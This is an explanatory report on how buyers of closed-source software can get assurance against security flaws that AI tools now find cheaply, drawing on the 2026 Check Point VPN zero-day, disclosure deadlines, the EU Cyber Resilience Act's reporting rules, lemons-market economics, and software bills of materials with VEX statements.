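# How buyers of closed-source software can get assurance against flaws that AI can find

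## What a buyer can and cannot check without the source code

Closed-source software is sold or rented without its source code, the human-readable text in which developers write a program. Most organisations rely on it. Like all large software, it contains security flaws, and customers who aren't allowed to read the code depend on someone else to find them before attackers do. People disagree about whether the company, a regulator, an inspector or the customers should be responsible for looking, and about what should compel them to do it. This question is older than AI, but AI models that search code for flaws have changed what each of these parties can do.

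### From a coding mistake to an installed fix

A developer writes source code with meaningful names and comments that explain what each part is for. A program called a compiler turns it into the binary, the machine code that a customer installs. Vendors often ship the binary "stripped", without the names and labels. Reverse engineering is working out what a program does from its binary. One step of it, decompiling, produces code that looks like source but lacks the comments and original names. A customer with the binary therefore has the whole program, including its mistakes, but not a readable version of it.

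Check Point sells gateways, devices at the edge of an organisation's network that let staff log in from outside over an encrypted connection called a virtual private network (VPN). Its developers made a mistake in how the gateways check a connecting user's digital certificate when using IKEv1, an outdated method for two machines to agree on encryption keys. The mistake let a stranger open a VPN session without a valid password. A flaw like this, which an attacker can use to break a system's security rules, is called a vulnerability, and a working method of using it in an attack is called an exploit.

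Attackers were exploiting the flaw before Check Point knew of it. According to Check Point's *Security Advisory* of June 2026, the earliest attack the company could trace was on 7 May, and it began investigating suspicious activity on 4 June. It released a fix on 8 June, 32 days after the earliest traced attack. Until then the flaw was a zero-day, a vulnerability for which the vendor has not yet issued a fix. Attackers used it against a few dozen organisations, and in one case Check Point tied the intruder to Qilin, a ransomware operation.

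Check Point published the patch along with the flaw's CVE, or public identifier, CVE-2026-50751. The flaw then became an N-day, a publicly known flaw that has a patch but remains open wherever the customer has not installed it. The patch itself can help attackers, because anyone can compare the old binary with the new one to find the mistake. Greig reported in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* (2026) that Google's analysts suspect attackers now use AI for that comparison. Attackers didn't need to compare the Check Point binaries, because researchers at the security firm watchTowr published an analysis and a working exploit after the patch came out. Help Net Security warned of a larger wave of attacks in *Researchers release details, PoC for exploited Check Point VPN flaw* (2026).

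Customers have to install the patch themselves, and this can take a while because large organisations first test whether an update breaks the systems around it, as the security writer Bruce Schneier notes in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026). Some Check Point customers also needed to move to a newer version, because four of the nine affected version branches had already reached the end of support, according to *Critical Check Point VPN Zero-Day Exploited in the Wild* (2026) by the security firm Rapid7. Rapid7 also advised customers to look for intruders even after patching, since a patch does not remove someone who is already inside.

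### A hospital group with two products

A hospital group, for example, might buy two closed-source products. One is a VPN appliance, much like Check Point's, that sits in the group's own server room and lets doctors log in from home. The other is payroll software sold as a service, so the program stays on the vendor's servers and staff use it through a browser.

The group holds the VPN's binary and can check for known flaws, and act on them, without the source code. It can read the version number off the device and look up which CVEs affect that version. It can also inspect its own settings. This mattered in June 2026 because the Check Point flaw could be exploited only on gateways that met four conditions. NHS England listed the conditions in *Exploitation of Authentication Bypass Vulnerability in Check Point VPN*, an alert to English health organisations dated 8 June. It required the organisations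 to change one of three settings and install the patch, and strongly recommended that they search their logs for traces of the attackers.

None of the checks on that list would have helped on 7 May, because each starts from a flaw that somebody has already found and published. NHS England considers it "almost certain" that attackers will keep exploiting flaws in VPN and firewall appliances as zero-days or shortly after disclosure, and they did so in the autumn. Zorz reported in *NetScaler zero-day exploitation escalates into mass attacks* (2026) that attacks on Citrix's NetScaler gateways grew from zero-day exploitation into mass exploitation in September. In October, *Ivanti Zero-Day Chain Gave Attackers Root Access to Fully Patched VPN* (Kovacs, 2026) described attackers taking full control of appliances whose owners had installed every available patch.

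The group has no copy of the payroll service's software, so it can't decompile a binary or look up a version number, and it sees only the logs the vendor chooses to share. But attackers have no copy to study either, and the vendor can fix its servers once for all customers, which largely eliminates the dangerous weeks between a patch's release and its installation. However, if the vendor discovers that its login page had a security flaw for a year, the group will find out only if the vendor discloses it.

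Access to the source code makes a buyer safer only if somebody reads the code and fixes the flaws before attackers exploit them. OpenEMR is a health-record system whose source code is public. In November 2026 attackers began exploiting five flaws in OpenEMR within 24 hours of the flaws receiving CVEs, as Baines found by watching decoy installations in seven countries (*OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, 2026).

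### Who can find a flaw, and who would say so

Five parties might find the next flaw in the hospital's VPN. They see different things, and their reasons for speaking up differ even more.

| Who | What they can see | What they gain by speaking | What they gain by silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Source code, its history, customers' fault reports | Customers who patch in time; a name for candour | No bad headlines; time to prepare a fix |
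| Outside researcher | The binary, if they can get a copy; of an online service, only what answers over the internet | Credit, sometimes a reward | A flaw they can sell |
| State agency | The binary, sometimes the source | Protection for its own citizens | A way into foreign systems |
| Attacker | The binary, and every published patch | Nothing | A way in that lasts until someone else finds it |
| Buyer | The binary, its own settings and logs; of an online service, its own data | A fix from the vendor | No awkward questions about its own security |

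Researchers commonly follow coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor first and publishes later, usually by an agreed deadline. A state agency that finds a flaw may have reason to keep it secret. Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) asks readers to imagine running an American intelligence agency that has just found a flaw in Windows 2000. Reporting it to Microsoft would protect 250 million Americans, while keeping quiet would allow operations against 400 million Europeans and 100 million Japanese. The agency's chief would get credit for successful operations abroad and would probably never hear about the foreign operations that succeeded in the United States.

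Keeping quiet about a flaw would be risky if others were likely to rediscover it soon. Anderson argued that rediscovery is unlikely. Suppose a product has a million bugs, and each turns up on average once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one bug. A defender who tests for 10 million hours a year will find about 10,000, and the chance that the attacker's bug is among them is about 1 percent. (Anderson's paper gives 100,000 bugs and 10 percent, which is ten times what his assumptions yield. Correcting the error strengthens his argument.) The model assumes that testers find bugs at random, which isn't true of two people who run the same search tool on the same program. Still, it explains why a defender can find thousands of flaws and miss the one an attacker finds.

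### Why careful vendors may not be able to charge for care

Hospitals want secure products, but competition may not reward the vendors who make them. The standard argument comes from the economist George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), which used second-hand cars as its example, and Anderson applied it to security. In Anderson's version, there are 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, the lemons, worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which is which. A buyer with even odds of getting either will offer $2,000. No owner of a good car sells at that price, so only lemons come to market. Buyers notice, and the price drops to $1,000.

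Akerlof showed that trade can stop entirely when buyers can't check quality. Suppose the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2, each owner values a car at its quality, and each buyer values it at one and a half times that. Every car should change hands, because buyers value it more than its owner does. But at any price *p* up to 2, only cars of quality below *p* are for sale. Their average quality is *p*/2, which is worth three quarters of *p* to a buyer. Above 2, every car is for sale, but the average car is worth only 1.5 to a buyer, so nobody buys at any price.

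Invented figures show how this applies to the hospital group. A VPN is worth $100,000 a year to the group if the vendor is careful and $60,000 if the vendor is careless, because the group expects more break-ins with a careless vendor's product. Careful work costs the vendor $85,000 per customer, and careless work costs $50,000. Half the vendors are careful, but the group cannot tell which, so it will pay at most the average value of $80,000. At that price, careful vendors lose $5,000 on every sale and careless ones make $30,000. Once the careful vendors quit or become careless, the group will pay at most $60,000. A careful product would have left the group and its vendor $15,000 better off in total, compared with $10,000 for a careless one.

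The problem is worse for software than for used cars because the owner of a good car can only keep it off the market, whereas a vendor can dismiss its code reviewers and go on selling the same product under the same name. Akerlof made the general point that when buyers judge by the average, the reward for good quality goes mostly to the whole group of sellers.

Some evidence suggests that buyers behave as the argument requires. A study by Menon and Sanyal, which appears in George Mason University's *The Cybercriminals Are Winning. Why Don't Consumers Care?* (2022), asked people about hypothetical software features. Respondents rated security features as harder to verify than other features and put a lower price on them, but the gap closed when a credible source vouched for the feature. The respondents were consumers thinking about apps. A hospital's purchasing department can ask tougher questions,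 but it cannot see the code either.

A more serious objection is that sellers do not know whether their products are secure either. *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010), a Financial Cryptography blog post written against Anderson, argues that Akerlof's market requires an informed seller, and that security vendors know as little as their customers. The Check Point episode supports this argument. The company learned of one flaw in its product from the attacks, and found a second, CVE-2026-50752, only when it then reviewed the same components with its own AI tool.

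The objection seems right about individual flaws, since Check Point did not know about the certificate mistake. But it seems wrong about effort. Any vendor knows how many people review its code, how long it leaves fault reports unanswered and which old parts nobody has opened in years. The hospital knows none of this, which is enough for the lemons argument to apply. Still, a rule that makes vendors reveal what they know will achieve little if they have not looked for flaws.

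### Three kinds of assurance

Akerlof listed some institutions that deal with the problem. Sellers give guarantees, professions license their members, and brand names let a disappointed customer retaliate by not buying again. Retaliation is weak in software, where, as Anderson pointed out, customers often stay because switching is expensive, and managers buy from big names partly because nobody gets fired for it. The hospital therefore has to ask for more definite assurance, which can cover the product, the vendor's process or compensation after harm.

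Assurance about the product is a report that somebody searched one version of one program by a stated method, and of what they found. Such a search of the hospital's VPN would have caught the certificate mistake only if it had covered the outdated IKEv1 code, and the result is out of date after the next update. Who pays for the search also matters. Anderson complained that under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, the vendor pays the evaluator and so looks for a lenient one.

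Assurance about the process covers how the vendor works, such as whether colleagues review code before release, how quickly the vendor answers a researcher's email, and how long old versions get patches. A vendor may put this in an attestation, a signed statement that it follows specified development practices. This assurance carries over from version to version, so it suits the payroll service, where the hospital never knows which version it is using. But a vendor can follow all of these practices and still ship the certificate mistake.

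Compensation gives the hospital no information about flaws. It moves the loss to someone else, which may change how carefully the vendor works. Anderson's example was cash-machine fraud. In the United States, a bank had to prove that a customer who disputed a withdrawal was wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong. American banks suffered much less fraud and spent less on security. But compensation would reach the hospital only after operations had been cancelled.

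### What changed in 2026

All three kinds of assurance used to run into the same obstacle, which was that a proper search for flaws took scarce experts a long time. In 2026 AI models made it cheap. Since Anthropic introduced its Claude Mythos Preview model in April, AI systems have found flaws faster than companies and governments can fix them, write Hendrix and Faler in *Bugmageddon?* (2026), who note that the year's count of disclosed vulnerabilities passed 100,000 in November, more than double the total for 2025. A researcher at the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Source code makes the search easier, though Schneier expected in April that models would soon manage with only the shipped product. Vendors, researchers and attackers can all afford to look now, and there are six main views on who should do the looking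 for the hospital and what should make them do it:

- The law should oblige vendors to report and publish flaws, so that buyers know what to patch and whom to avoid.
- Vendors should supply a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a product, so that a buyer can tell when a flaw in some shared library is also a flaw in its VPN.
- Vendors should pay for the harm their flaws cause, which would make carelessness expensive.
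- An independent party should inspect the source code on the buyer's behalf, or hold a copy in escrow and release it to the buyer if agreed events occur, such as the vendor's bankruptcy.
- Buyers and outside researchers should be free to test and decompile the products themselves.
- Vendors should do the searching, since they have the source code and only they can issue the fix.

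## The case for making vendors report and publish flaws

A vendor that learns of a flaw in its product can fix it at once, fix it when convenient, or do nothing and hope that nobody else finds it. Customers without the source code can't tell which it has chosen. Supporters of mandatory disclosure argue that a vendor can't quietly leave a flaw unfixed if it has to tell somebody about it by a fixed date. Researchers set the first such deadlines, and the European Union has set some by law since September 2026.

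### Why researchers set deadlines

The older form of coordinated disclosure had no deadline. The vendor decided how long it needed to confirm a flaw and to write and test a patch, and the researcher published the details only once the patch was out. Google's researchers worked that way for more than a decade, according to Google Project Zero (2019), the company's team for finding flaws in widely used software. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. Vendors had little reason to hurry, because the researchers had agreed to keep quiet until a patch was out.

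The team now gives vendors 90 days to patch a flaw. If a patch comes out in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing, so that customers can install it. A vendor that commits to releasing a patch within 14 days after the deadline may get that extra time. Otherwise the team publishes on day 90, even without a patch. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the limit is seven days. Google has extended the deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases, including Spectre and Meltdown, a group of processor flaws for which it allowed 216 days.

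Project Zero says that publishing an unpatched flaw, though it looks reckless, is seldom necessary (95 of 2,131 flaws by July 2025) and helps attackers little. A serious attack usually needs several flaws used in sequence, and a typical report describes only one. Anyone skilled enough to build the rest of the attack could probably have managed without the report. Google (2015) added that attackers invest considerably more in finding flaws than defenders do, so the most skilled attackers often already know about a flaw that Google finds in a prominent product.

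AI weakens the argument about skill, because models can now do much of the work of building an exploit. In The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the security expert Himanshu Anand argues that the assumptions behind the 90-day deadline no longer hold, including the assumption that whoever finds a flaw is probably the only person who has. Recent flaws in PHP, the language behind many websites, support him. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, reported that Calif found one of them with an OpenAI model and that Wiz found the same flaw independently. But this is an argument for shorter deadlines rather than for none, since Project Zero gave rediscovery as a reason for having deadlines. How short they can become depends on how fast vendors can produce and distribute patches, and the response to the PHP flaws took two months.

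In a trial that began in July 2025, Project Zero also announces the vendor, the product and the date the deadline expires within about a week of reporting a flaw, but gives no technical details. Willis (2025), who announced the trial for the team, wanted to alert companies that build another vendor's code into their own products and may be slow to pass on that vendor's fixes. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, had mixed feelings because the announcements put pressure on vendors but could cause needless panic.

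On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed 44 open reports from that year and six more that had passed their deadline without a fix. Five of the six were about Google's own Android and Pixel products, so a deadline evidently doesn't guarantee a patch even when the vendor employs the people who set it.

This gives the hospital group limited help. None of the reports on the list concerns a VPN gateway, because researchers choose what to examine. Their deadlines also don't apply to flaws that vendors find themselves. A law could cover every vendor and every flaw that vendors know about.

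### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU that connect to a device or network. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027, but Article 14, which covers reporting, has applied since 11 September 2026.

Two kinds of event trigger Article 14. One is an actively exploited vulnerability, a flaw for which there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. The other is a severe incident affecting the product's security, such as an intruder slipping malicious code into the vendor's updates. In either case the vendor must send three reports:

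- An early warning, within 24 hours of becoming aware. It can be very short, but must name the EU countries where the vendor knows the product is available.
- A fuller notification, within 72 hours of becoming aware. For an exploited flaw, it covers the general nature of the flaw and the exploit, and what users can do to protect themselves.
- A final report. For an exploited flaw, this is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available, and includes a description of the flaw and its severity. For a severe incident, it is due within a month of the 72-hour notification.

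The reporting period starts when a vendor becomes "aware". Under the European Commission's guidance, a vendor is aware once an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The firm warns vendors that they don't control how they find out, because a customer's complaint or a media report can also start the reporting period.

Vendors file their reports on a single platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The platform was still not live at the end of June, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *With Reporting Due on 11 September 2026* (2026), and it opened on the day the reporting duty began. According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a report normally goes to ENISA and, at the same time, to the national incident response team of the country where the vendor makes most of its cybersecurity decisions. That team forwards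 it to its counterparts in other EU countries where the product is available, and those teams can then warn organisations such as hospitals.

The vendor must also inform affected users directly and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves. This part of Article 14 matters most to the hospital, but it is less strict than the rest. *Get Ready*, a guide by Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues from the law firm Skadden, points out that it has no fixed deadline or required format. If the vendor is too slow, the national teams may tell users themselves.

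Article 14 applies to products on the market before the CRA, including those the vendor no longer supports. This would have mattered to the Check Point customers whose versions were out of support. However, Article 14 doesn't oblige the vendor to patch an old version. Werry and colleagues note that it doesn't strictly require a fix for any reported flaw, although they expect reporting to increase the pressure to provide one.

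A vendor that breaks Article 14 faces a fine of up to €15 million, or up to 2.5 percent of its worldwide annual turnover if that turnover is above €600 million. Small companies are exempt from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline. Reporting a flaw does not by itself increase a vendor's liability, which removes one reason to keep quiet.

These fines may not be available yet. Only Article 14 and the chapter on the bodies that assess products apply earlier than the rest of the CRA. On a plain reading, the article on fines therefore applies from 11 December 2027, although Addleshaw Goddard lists the penalties without mentioning a later start. If that reading is right, a vendor that hides an attack in 2026 breaks the law but can't yet be fined for it under the CRA.

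### What vendors may still keep to themselves

Article 14 does not cover most of the flaws a careful vendor knows about. A vendor need not report a flaw, however serious, until there is reliable evidence that somebody is exploiting it. The CRA lets anyone report other flaws voluntarily, but ENISA had not yet added voluntary reporting to the platform when it updated its FAQ in October 2026. It told outsiders to contact a national response team instead.

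The reports usually stay confidential. Once a fix is available, ENISA adds a publicly known flaw to the European vulnerability database, but only if the vendor agrees. A purchasing manager at the hospital therefore can't look up how many exploited flaws a VPN vendor has reported or how long it took to fix them, though this information would help the hospital judge how careful the vendor is.

A separate duty in the CRA's first annex comes closer to what buyers need. Once a vendor releases a security update, it must publish a description of the flaws it fixes, their severity and impact, and information that helps users identify affected products and deal with the flaws. In justified cases, the vendor may delay publication until users have had a chance to install the patch. The duty starts on 11 December 2027, and products already on the market by then are exempt unless the vendor substantially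 modifies them. So the VPN appliance already in the hospital's server room could fall under the duty to report but not the duty to publish.

The payroll service mostly falls outside both. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the CRA doesn't cover software that runs remotely and that users merely access, unless it supports the functions of a product that the CRA covers. The hospital therefore gets the least new information from the CRA about the product it knows least about.

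### The hospital's VPN under the timetable

Suppose the hospital group is in Germany, its VPN vendor makes its security decisions in Ireland, and the events of May and June 2026 happen to this vendor with Article 14 in force. Check Point began investigating on 4 June and released its fix on 8 June. Assume the vendor in this example becomes reasonably certain of an attack at noon on 5 June.

| Date | Event | Duty under Article 14 |
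|---|---|---|
| 7 May | Earliest traced attack | None, because the vendor doesn't know |
| 4 June | Vendor starts investigating | None until it is reasonably certain |
| 5 June, noon | Vendor is reasonably certain | Inform affected users; reporting clocks start |
| 6 June, noon | Work on the patch continues | Early warning due |
| 8 June, noon | Vendor releases the patch | Fuller notification due |
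| 22 June | Customers are installing the patch | Final report due |

Article 14 does nothing about the 29 days attackers have before any duty begins. The hospital could gain up to three days' notice before the patch. That would be useful because the Check Point flaw was exploitable only under certain settings, and a hospital that knew which ones could have changed them while it waited. But it would get this notice only if the vendor told its customers promptly. A vendor might prefer to wait for the patch, since a warning about a particular setting would also help other attackers find the flaw.

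The German response team might not be able to help sooner. If the vendor tells the Irish team that a patch is two days away, the Irish team may in some circumstances withhold the report from the German team until the patch is out. This rule is part of the EU's answer to the main objection to mandatory reporting.

### The danger of collecting unfixed flaws

Reports of unpatched flaws are useful to attackers, and the platform gathers them in one place. A leak would turn them into a "shopping list for attackers", according to cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the law. A government might also be tempted to use them, like the intelligence chief in Anderson's thought experiment.

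Since September 2021, China has required vendors to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of them, whether or not anybody is exploiting them. The rule also restricts what researchers may publish before a patch exists, and bars them from giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the vendor. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule was probably one reason hackers based in China were using more zero-days. The timing fits, though it doesn't show that any particular flaw passed from the ministry to the hackers.

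Europe's narrower trigger makes its collection of reports much less valuable to steal. Any unpatched flaw that a vendor must report under Article 14 is already known to some attacker. Stolen reports could still help other attackers exploit the same flaw, or alert a spy agency that somebody had noticed its exploit, but they wouldn't include the vendor's longer list of flaws that nobody has used yet. The first reports also contain little detail. In the list of form fields that Werry and colleagues compiled, the nature of the flaw is optional in the early warning and required only in general terms in the 72-hour notification. The full description becomes compulsory only in the final report, when a fix or workaround exists.

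The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/…* (2025), now numbered 2026/881, adds rules on when the national team that first receives a report may delay forwarding it. The team must judge that the security risks of sharing outweigh the benefits, and that restrictions on how recipients handle the report wouldn't be enough. At least one of four further conditions must also hold:

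- The vendor expects to provide a patch or other effective protection within 72 hours. If it doesn't arrive in time, the team must forward the report.
- The report contains enough information for someone to build an exploit.
- The team can give its counterparts enough partial information to protect their own countries.
- The team is acting as go-between in a coordinated disclosure that is still under way.

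The team may also bypass another country's team if a breach or poor security casts doubt on that team's ability to keep a secret. If the platform is breached, the team may stop forwarding reports through it. These rules limit what national teams share with each other but don't restrict ENISA's access, although cyberresilienceact.eu states that they do.

The safeguards protect better against leaks than against a government's temptation to exploit the flaws reported to it. Delaying the sharing of a report reduces the number of people who know about a flaw, but it also leaves one government knowing more than the others. In what the CRA calls "particularly exceptional circumstances", such as when the vendor indicates that wider sharing would harm the essential interests of the country receiving the report, even ENISA at first gets only an outline. ENISA can recommend that the national team share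 the rest, but Article 16 gives it no power to require this. The CRA's articles on reporting do not forbid a government from passing a report to its own intelligence service.

A government that did so would usually have little time to use the flaw, since the vendor already knows about it and must inform affected users. The objection is therefore much weaker against the European law than against the Chinese one. The Commission must report by 11 September 2028 on whether the power to delay is slowing the exchange of warnings.

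### What cheap discovery does to the trigger

The narrow trigger makes the platform safer but less useful to buyers, and AI is making this worse. Suppose the hospital's VPN vendor points a model at its own code, finds 300 flaws and fixes 50 of them in the first month. It doesn't have to report the other 250. An attacker with a similar model may find some of the same flaws and use one against a hospital. Article 14 applies only after someone has been attacked and there is reliable evidence of it, which can take weeks to appear, as it did at Check Point.

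A reporting duty that depends on what vendors know also favours those that don't look very hard. Addleshaw Goddard notes that the CRA doesn't require vendors to search their older products for signs of past attacks. A vendor that never investigates odd behaviour on customers' devices will rarely be certain that an attack has happened. From December 2027 the CRA will require regular security tests, which should help with new products. For the hospital's existing appliance, the evidence may have to come from customers or outside researchers.

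Legislators could extend the duty to every serious flaw that a vendor knows about. The number of reports would be a problem, because vendors currently have to enter each one by hand, and OpenAI expects AI discoveries like the PHP flaws to "increase sharply in the coming months". A greater problem is that the EU would then hold the kind of collection of flaws that makes the Chinese rule dangerous.

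Vendors could instead publish a list like Project Zero's, with the product and date of each report but no technical details. Willis argued that such announcements don't help attackers, since everybody knows that complex software has flaws. That argument is less convincing now that searching for flaws with AI is cheap. Of the 44 open reports on Project Zero's list in November, 33 concerned Apple products, and most of those named the code that handles images. An attacker could use that information to choose which code to search with a model. OpenAI warns in its own disclosure plan, as Zorz reported, that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability".

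A vendor could reveal less by publishing, for each product, only the number of known flaws it has not yet fixed and the age of the oldest one. A high number might mean only that the vendor had searched thoroughly, so the hospital would learn more from the age of the oldest flaw. The CRA doesn't require vendors to publish either figure.

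## The case for a list of software components

Vendors write only part of the code they sell. Much of the rest consists of components, ready-made pieces of software such as an encryption library, and many of these are open source. A flaw in a popular component is therefore in many closed products, whose buyers may not know about it. This happened in December 2021 with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in Log4j, a component that Java programs use to keep logs. Both open-source and proprietary products contained Log4j, and finding out which ones did was slow and costly, according to *Challenges of Producing Software Bill Of Materials for Java* (Balliu, Baudry and colleagues, 2023). A US review board suggested that the flaw could persist for "a decade or longer", according to *Poking Around in the Dark* (Reichmann, Krane and colleagues, 2026).

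Supporters of the SBOM want vendors to list the components of every product, so that buyers can check those components for publicly known flaws without seeing source code. AI strengthens the argument by increasing the number of published flaws. In 2026, researchers found flaws in PHP, partly with AI. A hospital that had a component list for every product could have learned within minutes which ones contained PHP.

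### Matching the list to a new flaw

Suppose the hospital group's VPN appliance runs GateVPN 9.2, an invented product with only three components. (Real lists are much longer. Balliu and colleagues give the example of a single Java library with 109 dependencies.) In simplified form, its SBOM looks like this:

| Component | Version | Identifier | Part of |
|---|---|---|---|
| webpanel | 4.0.1 | pkg:generic/webpanel@4.0.1 | GateVPN 9.2 |
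| tlskit | 3.1.4 | pkg:generic/tlskit@3.1.4 | GateVPN 9.2 |
| fastzip | 1.2.0 | pkg:generic/fastzip@1.2.0 | tlskit 3.1.4 |

The vendor chose webpanel and tlskit. It also got fastzip because tlskit needs it, which makes fastzip a transitive dependency. The vendor's developers may not know fastzip is there.

One morning a new CVE appears. Anyone who sends a specially made compressed file to a program containing fastzip 1.0 to 1.2.2 can take control of that program. The hospital then does the following:

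1. Its scanner, a program that stores the SBOMs of all its products, downloads the CVE record.
2. The scanner searches every SBOM for fastzip's identifier and finds it in the one for GateVPN.
3. It compares the versions. Since 1.2.0 is in the affected range, it raises an alert.
4. It follows the last column from fastzip to tlskit to GateVPN 9.2, so that staff know which product has the problem.
5. Staff ask the vendor for a patch. They can't replace fastzip inside a closed appliance themselves, but they can restrict access to the device while they wait.

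Without a list of a product's software components (an SBOM), a hospital would have to wait for the vendor to notice a published vulnerability (a CVE) in one of them and issue a warning. With an SBOM, the hospital can check for the vulnerable component itself, but only if the CVE record and the SBOM use the same name for it, and often they don't. Reichmann and colleagues found that different tools spelled one Java component's name three ways.

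The hospital can also use an SBOM before it buys. If most of the components are years out of date, the vendor probably isn't taking much care, and buyers of closed software have few other ways to find that out in advance.

### False alarms and the vendor's answer

A match means the product contains the flawed component, but an attacker may have no way to reach the flaw. GateVPN might use fastzip only to compress its own logs and never to open files from outside. The vendor might also have fixed its copy of fastzip without changing the version number. A scanner that compares only names and versions raises the same alert in all these cases.

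Such false alarms may be very common. Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025), in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, ran two popular scanners on 16 open-source projects in four programming languages and checked every alert by reading the code. They confirmed nine of the 113 alerts, so 92 percent were false. In one Ruby project, the scanners reported ten flaws in a large general-purpose library. Nearly all concerned web attacks, and the project never loaded the parts of the library that contained these flaws. When the researchers kept only the alerts about functions that the projects used, 42 remained, including all nine real ones. The sample is small, and they concede that they may have overlooked unusual ways to attack. Even so, a hospital with hundreds of products could spend most of its checking time on false alerts.

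The hospital can't easily do what Zhou and colleagues did, because it doesn't have GateVPN's source code. The vendor does, and can publish whether the flaw affects its product in a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement. The statement lists a product, a flaw and one of four statuses: "affected", "not affected", "fixed" or "under investigation". If the vendor states that GateVPN 9.2 is not affected because it never opens outside files with fastzip, the hospital's scanner can drop the alert automatically.

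VEX is only a format for the vendor's answer, and Zhou and colleagues point out that it does not check whether that answer is true. A vendor short of developers has an obvious reason to choose "not affected". The hospital has to trust the answer, although a false written statement might help the hospital in a later dispute.

Some tools produce VEX documents automatically, but their results differ widely. Churakova, Ekstedt and Schmid (2025), in *Vexed by VEX Tools*, ran seven of them on the same 48 container images, which are packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run. One tool reported 191 flaws and another 18,680. For the two tools that agreed most, 69 percent of the flaws reported by either were reported by both. The tools' use of different flaw databases explained more of the disagreement than any other factor tested. A VEX statement therefore gives the hospital much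 more assurance if the vendor's developers have examined the code than if a tool has looked up the versions again.

VEX data also seems to be rare inside SBOMs. CycloneDX, one of the two common SBOM formats, can hold VEX data, but *A Practical Solution to Systematically Monitor Inconsistencies in SBOM-based Vulnerability Scanners* (2025) reports that a search found no real SBOMs that contained any. Some large companies, including Cisco, publish VEX documents separately.

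### What vendors should put in the list

In 2021, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration set out seven data fields that every SBOM should contain. On 29 July 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner agencies from several countries replaced them with a list of 17 fields. The table groups the fields in CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) by what they describe and shows the older ones under their new names.

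| What the fields describe | In the 2021 version | New in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Each component | Producer, name, version, identifiers, dependency relationship | Hash value, hash algorithm, licence |
| The SBOM itself | Author, timestamp | Author's signature, format name, format version, SBOM version, tool name, tool version, generation context |

A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. The hospital can use it to check that a file on the appliance is the one listed in the SBOM. The generation context records whether the author made the SBOM from the source code or the finished binary.

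For the hospital, the new rules on coverage matter more than the new fields. The 2021 version called for only top-level components, so GateVPN's vendor could have left out fastzip. CISA and its partners now ask for every component, including all transitive dependencies, so that a buyer can conclude that a new flaw in an unlisted component doesn't affect the product. If information is missing, the SBOM's author should state whether it is unknown or withheld. Buyers may treat an SBOM as incomplete if the author withholds essential data.

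However, the minimum elements that CISA and its partners set for an SBOM don't cover its accuracy or completeness. The signature proves who made the list and that nobody has changed it since, but a vendor can sign a list that omits fastzip. For buyers who want to check the list, CISA and its partners suggest tools that search the binary for unlisted components.

The minimum elements also do not require anyone to supply an SBOM, as TechInformed points out. The US government withdrew its mandatory attestation in January 2026 and lets each federal agency decide whether to require an SBOM.

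The EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes SBOMs compulsory from 11 December 2027. The vendor must write the SBOM in a common machine-readable format, but it only has to cover top-level components, so fastzip could still be missing. The vendor must keep the SBOM in its technical documentation for the authorities, but doesn't have to give customers a copy. The Act also doesn't require VEX, according to *Augmenting Software Bills of Materials with Software Vulnerability Description* (2025).

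The hospital will therefore have to ask for the SBOM in its contract, which is easier for a large hospital group than for a small clinic. Even if the hospital never sees the list, it may benefit, because a vendor that has to find out what its product contains can watch for new flaws in those components. From the same date, the CRA will require the vendor to deal with those flaws.

### How accurate the lists are

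Vendors generally make SBOMs with automatic tools, and researchers have repeatedly tested these tools. Balliu and colleagues ran six of them on 26 open-source Java projects, which had between 3 and 749 dependencies. They compared the results with the dependencies reported by Maven, the program that builds the projects. The tools listed different components for the same project. Two of the six produced different files when the researchers ran them twice, though for one only the order of the entries changed.

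Later work suggests that much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of what belongs in the list. *Mind the Gap* (Prado, Boinot and colleagues, 2026) tested three tools on 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects. It compared each tool's list with the project's lockfile, which records the exact version of every component that the project installs. On the JavaScript projects, cdxgen found about 99 percent of the components, while Syft found 44 percent and Trivy 33 percent.

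The figures are low largely because Syft and Trivy leave out components that developers use only while writing and testing the software. In one project, Syft listed all 2,249 components needed to run the program and none of the 4,930 needed only for development. Development components matter to the vendor because an attacker could tamper with one to get malicious code into the product, but the hospital mostly needs to know about the components it receives. A more serious problem for the hospital is that Syft and Trivy produced empty lists when Prado and colleagues removed the lockfiles.

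Zhou and colleagues found that, for Python, Rust, Ruby and PHP projects with lockfiles, Syft and Trivy agreed completely with each other and with the lockfiles. But this shows only that the tools can copy a lockfile correctly, and a product may contain components that aren't in its lockfile.

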